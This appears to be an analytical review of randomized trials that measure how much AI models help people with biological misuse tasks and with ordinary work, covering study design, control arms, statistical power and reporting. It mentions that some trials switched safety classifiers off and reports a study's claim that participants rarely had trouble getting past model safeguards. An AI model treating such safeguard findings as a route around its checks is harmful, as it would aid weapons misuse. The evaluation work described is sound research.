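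The reviewers also suspected that an automated test of biological design had underestimated the model. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the test. The model had two hours of tool use and up to a million tokens, the units of text that models process. That many tokens would cost $50 at the price of its sister model, Fable 5.1, while the human effort would cost $300 to $750 at the reviewers' estimate of $150 to $250 an hour for a suitable scientist. The reviewers recommended giving the model a larger budget or showing how its score changes with its budget. Price is a crude way to compare human and model effort, but a test meant to find the limits of a model's ability should not stop the model early over such a small expense.

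They were most concerned about the lack of outside checks. Anthropic had given third parties a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess for other dangers, such as the risk of the model acting on its own, but had disclosed no equivalent assessment for chemical and biological weapons. By contrast, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had spent a week red-teaming an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and outside groups had tested another, Mythos Preview, for chemical and biological risks.

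The reviewers asked for an assessor who could see the unpublished data, question Anthropic and then publish a conclusion. SecureBio has already done something similar for one of the company's Risk Reports. An assessor with that access could also check the control arms' results and why the pass marks changed.

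## What happened when novices did the work themselves?

The biologists in Anthropic's trials wrote protocols but did not have to carry them out. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether AI helps novices with the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI did not increase the number of people who finished the main sequence of tasks, though it probably helped with parts of it. A study that gave novices models of the same generation for computer-based biology tasks found a much larger benefit.

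### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. A random draw then put 77 people in the AI arm and 76 in an internet-only control arm. Control participants could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read online forums but not post on them. Active Site blocked chatbots on their devices and on the network. Four control participants later said they had used AI during the study, but leaving them out did not change any of the conclusions.

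The AI arm had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters companies use to catch dangerous requests. The models themselves could presumably still refuse a request, so they were not necessarily helpful-only.

The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately (pipetting), keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the "core sequence", which stands in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site chose low-risk materials that were incompatible with each other, so finishing every task could not produce anything dangerous.

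Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked.

Active Site mixed the samples from the two arms before assessing them, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. They judged success mainly by laboratory measurements. In planning trials, by contrast, a well-written answer may impress the graders even if the method would fail.

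The team registered its main outcome before participants started, and its detailed analysis plan before the analysts learned who was in which arm. It later changed some rules, including the pass mark for virus production, which it lowered after the laboratory work ended because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark reliably. The team still didn't know which arm the samples came from, so it could not have chosen the new mark to favour one arm.

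The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

### Who finished

| Task | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
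| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without, far fewer than Active Site had planned for. The result doesn't show that AI made novices worse, because the AI arm would have been ahead if two more people in it had finished. The interval includes both a large reduction in the success rate and an increase of more than two and a half times.

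The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without it (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, as OpenAI had, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025), but this comparison excludes people who dropped out, so it is not an intention-to-treat analysis. The trial also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, which neither result meets.

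People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts rather than four. These figures are not independent evidence, because they come from the same participants growing the same cells, but AI probably helped with this task.

### The pooled estimate

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. It assumes that the tasks are related, so the results of one can help to estimate AI's effect on another. For example, the results for cell culture, which had 95 successes, can help to estimate the effect on virus production, which had only 23. The model also allows for some participants being better than others at every task.

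The model estimates that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, the true figure has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimate is slightly lower, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it lacks the protection of preregistration. They compared four versions of the statistical model by how well each predicted data it had not seen, and all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But all four used the same data and the same basic assumption that the tasks are alike. The estimate of 1.42 is a reasonable guess at what a larger trial might find, but it is much weaker evidence than a result of the same size on the preregistered main outcome would have been.

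Hong and colleagues also say that effects above about 2.6 are unlikely. That applies to novices like these using mid-2025 models on a typical task, not to more skilled attackers.

The researchers then looked at how far people got when they did not finish. They divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. For 21 of these, all but the final step of molecular cloning, the completion rate was higher in the AI arm than in the control arm. Active Site's own summary gives the count as 16 of 17. Another statistical model estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

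Anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward and the 21 steps are not independent evidence. Some steps were also easy, such as starting a task or asking for materials. In molecular cloning, people with AI first requested materials sooner than the control arm but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Starting faster could still matter to someone who had more than eight weeks.

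### How people used the models

People in the AI arm averaged 23 prompts a day, but use varied widely. Some hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph could show the model what had gone wrong.

Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful. Hong and colleagues could check this only for cell culture, where enough people succeeded. Each standard deviation increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. The comparison could also understate how useful the models were if people who were stuck asked more questions.

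Reasoning ability was a better predictor. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. AI access multiplied the odds by about 1.8, a similar difference. However, only 127 participants took the reasoning test, and they took it at the end of the study.

Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful source. In the AI arm, YouTube ranked above any single language model, but participants had several models to choose from, which may have split their votes. Still, video has an advantage for physical work because a beginner can watch someone's hands.

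Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm became less convinced that the models were helping them, while control participants became more convinced that AI would have helped. The developers in METR's study kept believing that AI made them faster when it had slowed them down, but they did not have weeks of failed experiments to learn from.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a much smaller trial, with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five also had ChatGPT running o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Everyone had three days to get a harmless bacterium to produce a precursor of insulin, and could start again if they failed.

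Three of the five people with AI completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had completed it. Laboratory tests confirmed the product for three people with AI and two without. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still get at least three of the four first-attempt successes by chance about 26% of the time. Staff helped people who were stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to write a prompt, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

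During preparations for the trial, the researchers watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. This seemed to stop with o1, but people complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

The paper uses observations like these to argue that formal significance tests do not make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. It favors close observation, which could show where a safeguard might interrupt an attacker or where a better answer would help a student. It adds that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer about uplift.

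There is a convincing argument for detailed observation, but not against formal tests. Researchers use random assignment and large samples because people differ, and watching five people cannot show how often a problem occurs. Companies also make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to apply the safeguards for CB-1. Active Site's trial shows that researchers can combine a formal test with detailed observation. Its main outcome revealed little, but the records of steps and conversations helped explain why.

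The Los Alamos paper also recommends a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, so that AI has room to help. Active Site's core sequence was such a task, but almost nobody in the AI arm finished it either, so the result was nearly uninformative. It would help to follow another of the paper's recommendations and divide the procedure into separate segments, letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before.

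### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, and SecureBio. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Novices worked on eight sets of biology questions and coding problems, using either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which Active Site's participants also used. Most questions had a time limit of an hour and a half, but the longest task allowed 13 hours.

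Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies (the risk ratio) is roughly 3.5, still a large effect.

| Question set | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
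| Practical work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had an expert score. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this result is less dramatic than it sounds. The experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

The study also departs from the design of a standard randomized trial. Ten people with mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random. As with METR's developers, collecting many answers doesn't make up for having so few participants. Another 47 participants, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and long-form problems, each under only one of the two conditions.

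AI made no clear difference to the longest task, on which the control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Both groups received a published paper containing key information for the task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed the need to search the literature, which may be where AI would have helped most. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence for any explanation.

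On most of the question sets where the two could be compared, the best model working alone did better than novices using models. In molecular biology, for instance, it scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. Novices may have overruled correct answers or failed to ask for the model's best work. Biologists using Mythos Preview likewise did not measurably improve on what the model could write alone. The exception among the question sets was one of very hard general science questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%.

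Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards barely hinder misuse. The figure comes from participants' comments rather than a test of the safeguards. Many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory methods, which a model might have no reason to refuse.

### Why the results differ

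Risk ratios exaggerate the gap between the results on computer tasks and those in the laboratory. Accuracy on the computer tasks rose by about 12 percentage points, and success at cell culture rose by about 14. The risk ratios are roughly 3.5 and 1.25 because the base rates were 5% and 55%. But the difference in base rates explains only part of the gap. Few people succeeded at molecular cloning or the core sequence without AI, so AI could have multiplied those success rates, but there was no sign that it did.

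More than half of the control arm taught themselves cell culture from the internet, although Active Site had expected beginners to struggle with it because it depends on practical skill, such as seeing whether cells are healthy. Free videos and written guides cover standard laboratory techniques well, so a chatbot can add less here than on questions chosen because they are difficult.

Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language. A person who copies such a question into a chatbot gives it a clear description of the problem. A novice in a laboratory may see only that the cells look wrong, without knowing which details matter or whether the chatbot's answer makes sense. Confidence is also a poor guide. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants with AI who were completely certain of an answer were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory,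 a wrong answer may waste several days.

Laboratory work also has to succeed at every stage, while people taking a test get credit for each correct answer. Suppose AI raises the success rate at one stage from 50% to 80%, but only one person in ten gets through the remaining stages. The share who finish everything then rises from 5% to 8%. In an arm of 77 people, that is an increase from about four people to about six, which a trial could easily miss.

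SecureBio and RAND reviewed the conversations from Active Site's trial and found that the models often gave incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in molecular cloning, where models frequently produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Manual skill can't make up for starting an experiment with the wrong materials, so these findings challenge the idea that tacit knowledge was the barrier to completing the core sequence.

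If novices failed because the AI's advice was wrong, a more accurate model could help them succeed without any improvement in their manual skill, but it may not help much if they failed mainly because they lacked practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 advise more accurately than those in the trial. This makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models, but it doesn't show that novices would now succeed, because nobody has repeated the laboratory work with the better advice.

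Better computer tests might narrow the gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. According to the paper, existing benchmarks rely on images and charts selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results. The new tasks test the model's interpretation, but they don't test whether a person at the bench could give it the right information or act on its answer.

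There appears to be no published wet-lab trial of models released in 2026, or of experienced scientists working with and without AI. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Active Site's trial used ordinary molecular biology tasks, so repeating it with newer models would also show whether they help students with useful work. Active Site plans to repeat the trial and says the method could extend to people with more training, such as doctoral students.

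## Are the two kinds of trial designed alike?

Productivity trials and misuse trials share a basic design but differ in whom researchers recruit, what they assign at random and what they count as success. The table compares METR's first trial, the consulting experiment at BCG and four misuse trials. The Anthropic row covers the series in which biologists wrote a virology protocol.

| Trial | Who took part | Unit randomized | Control arm could use | Task length | Main outcome | Blind grading | Refusals | Registered in advance | Data published |
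|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues (METR) | 16 experienced developers | 246 tasks | Search engines, but no generative AI tools | 2 hours on average | Self-reported time | No graders | On | Unclear | Yes |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues (BCG) | 758 consultants | People | No AI | Roughly 40 or 85 minutes | Graded quality, correct answer | Yes | On | Yes | Unclear |
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | 36 researchers in 12 teams | Teams | Internet | Up to 80 hours each, over seven weeks | Graded viability of a plan | Unclear | On | Unclear | Scores for each plan |
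| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | People | Internet | Up to 5 hours for five tasks | Graded answers | Yes | Off for biologists, on for students | Unclear | Summary figures |
| Anthropic | Usually about 10 biologists per group | People, but unclear if at random | Internet | 16 hours in recent rounds | Rubric score, critical failures | Unclear | Off | Some pass marks | Summary figures |
| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | 153 novices | People | Internet without AI search summaries | 156 hours over eight weeks | Completed laboratory tasks | Yes | Safety filters off, but models could still refuse | Yes | Detailed results; raw data unclear |

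The design of a trial depends only partly on whether it studies useful work or misuse. The BCG experiment studied useful work, as METR's trial did, but its design is closer to that of OpenAI's misuse trial. The BCG and OpenAI trials both randomized people rather than tasks, gave them a few hours at most, tested GPT-4 and used blind graders who scored answers out of 10. RAND and Active Site both studied misuse, but RAND judged written plans while Active Site measured what people made in a laboratory.

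### Comparing people with themselves

METR could compare each developer's work with and without AI because developers have a steady supply of separate jobs. Most misuse trials set one long task, and participants can learn a skill such as growing cells only once. If Active Site had given everyone four weeks without AI and then four weeks with it, participants would have started the second half with a month's practice. It therefore randomly assigned them to separate groups.

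Hong and colleagues took unusual care over random assignment. An independent statistician carried it out with a public source of random numbers, using times the team had registered beforehand, so outsiders could check that nobody had put the best candidates in one arm. METR used a less formal procedure and assigned 25 early tasks by a different method, but excluding those tasks made little difference to the result.

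Some misuse trials can compare the same people with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with short biology questions. But a trial that uses short questions can't show whether AI helps someone complete a project that takes several weeks.

The two designs also lose data in different ways. METR's developers supplied their own tasks, so they could hold back the ones they didn't want to do without AI. Active Site set the tasks, so its participants could only stop attending. Twenty-five of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis included them and counted any task they hadn't finished as a failure.

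### Workers and stand-ins for attackers

METR's developers worked on their own projects, and BCG's consultants did tasks much like their usual work. Researchers can't recruit terrorists for a misuse trial, so they must decide which traits of an attacker matter and find law-abiding people who share them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends recording participants' education, scientific background and experience with AI, so readers can judge how well they stand in for attackers. It warns against relying on an organization's own staff or people with security clearances, who may know much more than the attackers of interest. RAND drew most of its participants from its own researchers.

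An attacker's motivation is even harder to imitate. BCG's consultants risked losing recognition that counted towards their bonuses. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus at the end, which is unlikely to make them as persistent as someone committed to a violent cause. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests paying for results to bring motivation closer to an attacker's, but this also gives people in the control arm a reason to cheat.

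Productivity trials sometimes use stand-ins too. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about studying legal work with law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. With more money, that researcher could repeat the trial with lawyers to see whether the students were a good substitute, but nobody can run the equivalent check on a misuse trial.

### What counts as doing better

METR measured time, which makes sense when nearly all developers will finish the job eventually and benefit from finishing sooner. Misuse trials measure whether people succeeded or how close they came, because an attacker who would otherwise have failed benefits only if AI gets them past the step that would have stopped them.

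It is difficult to judge closeness to a real attack from a document. Many of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* found paper exercises "highly dubious" as a proxy for one. That criticism applies to the RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic trials, but much less to Active Site's.

Participants in both kinds of trial know whether they have AI, and this may affect how hard they try. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests giving the control arm the same software with the AI features switched off. This would keep researchers from crediting AI with gains from a better layout, but participants would still notice that the AI was missing. Blind graders remove one source of bias, though they may recognize an AI answer by its style. Active Site's laboratory measurements avoid this problem. METR relied on times reported by developers who knew when they had used AI, so it mattered that screen recordings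 gave a similar result.

Refusals matter much more in misuse trials than in productivity trials, which normally test the product as sold because that is what people use at work. A company deciding how strong to make its safeguards also needs to know how much the model could help with misuse if those safeguards failed, and it can estimate that only from a trial with refusals turned off.

The number of models also matters because, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, people with several models can ask one to check another's answers. Active Site's participants had models from three companies, so its result can't be attributed to any one of them. Anthropic tests its models one at a time because it has to make a decision about each release.

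### What should the control arm be allowed to use?

People always have some technology available. As one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues, programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, so a trial of Copilot measures what it adds to older tools. Choosing which tools the comparison group can use has become harder now that ordinary search engines use AI to answer questions.

METR and Active Site set different limits on AI use in the control arm. On jobs where AI was forbidden, Becker and colleagues at METR banned chatbots and any autocomplete based on a language model, but allowed search engines, which they acknowledged sometimes use AI. Hong and colleagues at Active Site blocked both chatbots and AI summaries in search results. The same model would probably look more helpful under Active Site's rule, because the control arm gets less help from AI.

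Suppose 5% of novices could complete a task with the internet as it was in 2023, 10% with today's internet and its AI search results, 12% with a chatbot from last year, and 15% with a new model. Depending on the control arm, the new model's risk ratio is

15% / 5% = 3, 15% / 10% = 1.5, or 15% / 12% = 1.25.

All three figures are correct. The first estimates how much AI has changed what novices can do since 2023, the second how much the new model adds to an ordinary search, and the third how much it adds to a model that people already have. In early 2023, before AI summaries were common in search results, researchers could estimate the first two with a single internet-only control arm. Now they have to choose between them, and readers can't tell which one they chose if the report describes the control arm only as having "internet access."

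Comparing a new model with last year's is realistic, since an attacker can already use last year's. But small increases accumulate. If six releases in a row each had a risk ratio of 1.25 over the one before, the total increase would be

1.25⁶ ≈ 3.8,

even though no single comparison looked alarming. One of the practitioners called this a "boiling frog" problem.

Anthropic's 2023 baseline avoids this by keeping the comparison fixed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes the company as describing one version of the control condition as "2023 level online resources", and interprets this as a way to keep AI out of the control arm. Anthropic's policy on novel weapons instead uses a hypothetical world with the best AI models of 2023, which included GPT-4. People with GPT-4 would probably do at least slightly better than people with only websites, so a new model would look less helpful against the policy's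 baseline.

A fixed baseline also becomes harder to recreate each year. Researchers can block AI summaries, but they can't easily remove every web page that AI has helped to write, and they can't undo what participants have already learned from AI. A biology student who joins a trial in 2026 may have used a chatbot throughout their degree.

The best solution is probably two control arms, one as close as possible to 2023 conditions and one with the tools an attacker could use today. Anthropic came close to this when it compared Mythos Preview with both the internet alone and Opus 4.6. A second control arm requires more participants, which is a serious drawback when each arm has only about ten.

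Productivity researchers also find that people refuse to join the control arm. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) criticizes posts that treated METR's second trial as proof of an 18% gain even though METR itself doubted the data. METR plans to supplement its trials with observational data, such as records of how developers use AI. It cites an estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes about 4% of the changes saved to GitHub. Misuse researchers can't rely on such data, because very few people try to make biological weapons and those who do keep it secret.

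### Problems that practitioners report

Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 people for their interviews in July and August 2025, and 16 took part. Only one worked for an AI company, so the interviews cover academic and non-profit trials better than the trials companies use when deciding whether to release models. The studies the interviewees discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, and all but one were randomized trials. Nine had been published and four were under review.

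Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges and nine solutions from the interviews. The table pairs each challenge with one solution, though most solutions address several challenges. The last column is a judgement based on the trials above, because the paper doesn't sort the challenges this way.

| Challenge | What goes wrong | One proposed solution | Falls harder on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The task covers only part of what matters | Shared libraries of tasks | Misuse trials, which can't use the real task |
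| Control conditions | Everyday tools already contain AI | Agreed conventions for control arms | Both |
| Recruitment | The right people are unavailable or too expensive | AI agents as extra participants in pilot studies | Misuse trials |
| Skill with AI | Participants' skill varies and changes over time | Training before the trial | Misuse trials, where the worst case is a skilled user |
| Changing models | The company updates the model during the trial | Access to fixed versions | Long trials of either kind |
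| Interference | People share tips, or the control arm uses AI | Separate rooms, restricted laptops, monitoring | Both, especially over weeks or months |
| Expectations | Belief in AI changes how people behave | Later analysis of usage records | Productivity trials that rely on self-reports |
| Documentation | Secrecy hides the methods | Expert advice on security, with fuller reports for approved readers | Misuse trials |
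| Interpretation | Results soon describe old models and less practised users | Studies of staged product launches | Misuse trials, when companies use them to judge future risk |

A company can change a model without announcing it. One practitioner preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that the same public model had started refusing more requests. Active Site knew when its models changed, and it added GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. Everyone in the AI arm got the new models at the same time, so the comparison with the control arm was still fair, but the trial measured the effect of access to a changing set of models over one summer.

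To limit interference, Active Site also kept the two arms in separate spaces, gave participants restricted laptops and phones, blocked email and messaging, and told them not to study the tasks at home. These rules made the comparison cleaner but less realistic, because a real attacker could study at home and ask friends for help. Practitioners suggested an "amnesty" after a trial, in which participants could admit to cheating without punishment so that researchers could exclude their data.

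Some of the solutions suit only one kind of trial. A company that introduces a tool in stages can compare the teams that have it with those still waiting, as the electronics manufacturer did with Copilot. A misuse trial could not ethically use this design, because it would mean giving attackers a weapons assistant.

### Reporting standards and secrecy

*Principles and Guidelines* (May 2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials of any kind, drawing on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. It recommends that researchers register their plan, justify the control arm, report who was blind to what, and publish their data, code and materials. The guidelines are a draft standard, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves trials.

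Productivity researchers can follow most of them. METR published the data from its first trial, and CMU Statistics' *Effect of AI on programming productivity* uses that data for an exercise in which students build their own statistical models of the effect.

Misuse researchers can't be as open, because a good plan or a useful conversation with a model might help an attacker. One guideline suggests offering the control group access to the AI after the study. That is fair to office workers who went without it, but unwise when the AI answers questions about biological weapons.

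*STREAM (ChemBio)* lets companies leave sensitive details out of their public reports if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The standard's 28 scored criteria cover automated tests rather than trials with people, but an appendix gives provisional advice on human studies. It recommends that researchers explain how they designed the task, recruited participants and limited cheating, what AI training participants had, which models they used and whether safeguards were on.

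Researchers can report most details of a trial's design without helping anyone make a weapon, so security is a poor excuse for leaving out whether the trial assigned people at random or whether its graders were blind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* and Paskov and colleagues both cite Anthropic's report on Claude 4 as an example of a published study whose methods outsiders can't properly examine. One practitioner complained that company reports often leave out even the time limit: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

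Active Site's paper shows that a misuse trial can be much more open. Experts in biosecurity, virology and national security approved its publication after reviewing the risks. Hong and colleagues described the randomization, the blinding, the rules for the control arm and the changes to the pass marks. They also reported that the study meets the 2025 version of CONSORT, the checklist medical researchers use for reporting randomized trials.

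## Could these trials have detected an effect that mattered?

With about 76 people in each arm, Active Site's trial would almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase in the number of novices who finished the core sequence. It would have missed a doubling about seven times in ten. Most other misuse trials were much smaller. Whether a trial was large enough depends on how much help from AI would be dangerous, which Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, doesn't quantify.

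### What Active Site planned for

Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to choose the size of their trial. They assumed a success rate for each task, with and without AI, and combined these into a rate for the core sequence.

| Task | Without AI: assumed | Without AI: observed | With AI: assumed | With AI: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
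| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| Core sequence | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Multiplying the three assumed rates without AI gives 13%. The plan's figure of 18.8% is higher because Hong and colleagues expected people who succeeded at cell culture to be more likely to succeed at virus production. The rates used in the simulations were nearly right for cell culture without AI, but far too high for the other two tasks.

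The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI, z₁ depends on the significance threshold and z₂ on the power. For a one-sided 5% test with 90% power, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 1.282. With rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, n comes to 72. A slightly fuller version of the formula gives 75, the figure in the plan.

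Outside forecasters were less optimistic, but their forecasts were still too high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The forecasts for the core sequence were 12% without AI and 27% with it. If those had been the true rates, the trial would have had about 76% power, and reaching 90% would have taken nearly 120 people per arm.

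After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%. They reported about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a 12.3% success rate with AI) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (a 17.4% success rate).

The researchers don't name the test behind these power figures, which matters because they changed tests. They had preregistered a one-sided z-test, which relies on an approximation that works badly when few people succeed. Before learning who was in which arm, they replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious. The formula for a one-sided z-test at the 5% level gives power of about 34% and 67%, close to the published figures. With Fisher's test, power is only about 24% and 58%, so the trial was somewhat weaker than the paper suggests.

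Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power, again with a one-sided 5% z-test, would take

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 250

people per arm, or about 280 with Fisher's test. At 156 hours per person, even 500 participants would need 78,000 hours in the laboratory, more than three times what Active Site scheduled.

### What the other trials could detect

Trials that grade answers compare averages instead of success rates. For these, the smallest difference a trial can detect with 80% power on a two-sided 5% test is roughly

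2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two arms. The last column of the table converts this difference into the share of the control arm that an average participant with AI would outscore.

| Comparison | Group sizes | Smallest detectable difference | Control arm outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang, writing | About 227 and 227 | 0.3 | 60% |
| BCG shoe task, both AI arms combined | About 257 and 128 | 0.3 | 62% |
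| OpenAI, experts or students | 25 and 25 | 0.8 | 79% |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview against internet only | 12 and 6 | 1.4 | 92% |
| RAND, both models combined | 8 and 4 teams | 1.7 | 96% |

The formula makes the smallest trials look more sensitive than they were. A t-test, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread of scores from only a few people, raises the last two figures to about 1.5 and 1.9. OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons also raised the difference its trial could detect from 0.8 to about 1.1 standard deviations.

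*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there are no earlier results. Individuals working with AI at Procter & Gamble gained 0.37 standard deviations, a useful improvement. A trial with 25 people per arm would detect a gain of that size only about a quarter of the time.

Small trials can detect large effects. In Anthropic's trial, biologists with Mythos Preview scored significantly higher than those with only the internet. But with 12 people in one group and 6 in the other, the observed difference has to be about one standard deviation to be significant. If the true effect were half that, the result would usually not be significant, and when it was, the estimate would be about twice the true effect. A significant result from such a trial is therefore better evidence that AI helped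 than of how much it helped.

Wet-lab trials before Active Site's were even smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published misuse trials, including a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic that had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) If the participants were split evenly into two groups, Fisher's one-sided test could have given a significant result only if everyone with AI succeeded and everyone without it failed.

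Researchers looking for rare successes need many participants even without a control arm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests at least 100 people in the AI arm as a starting point for observing an outcome that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one such case, and a 95% chance requires about 300 people. In Anthropic's exercise, none of ten biologists produced a plan of serious concern, but with so few participants, that result can't rule out a success rate of up to 26% among similar people.

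Productivity trials can be imprecise too. The combined estimate from the trials at Microsoft, Accenture and the electronics manufacturer had a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so even with nearly 5,000 developers, the trials together had 80% power only to detect a gain of about 29% or more.

### How METR managed with 16 people

METR's interval, from 2% to 39% more time, is fairly narrow for a trial with 16 participants. It implies a standard error of about 0.08 on METR's logarithmic scale. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives about 0.22, so the trial had 80% power to detect a time saving of about 20% or a slowdown of about 25%.

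METR achieved this by comparing each developer's jobs with that developer's other jobs. Suppose that, after adjusting for the forecast length of each job, times still vary by 0.6 on the log scale from job to job, and some developers are generally faster than others, with a spread of 0.4. When researchers randomly assign jobs, the differences between developers largely cancel out. The standard error is about

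2 × 0.6 / √246 ≈ 0.08.

If METR had instead assigned eight developers to work with AI and eight without it, those differences would have stayed in the comparison. With about 15 jobs each, the standard error would be

√[(0.4² + 0.6²/15) × 4/16] ≈ 0.21,

and the trial could reliably detect only a saving of 45% or more. Matching METR's precision would take nearly 120 developers.

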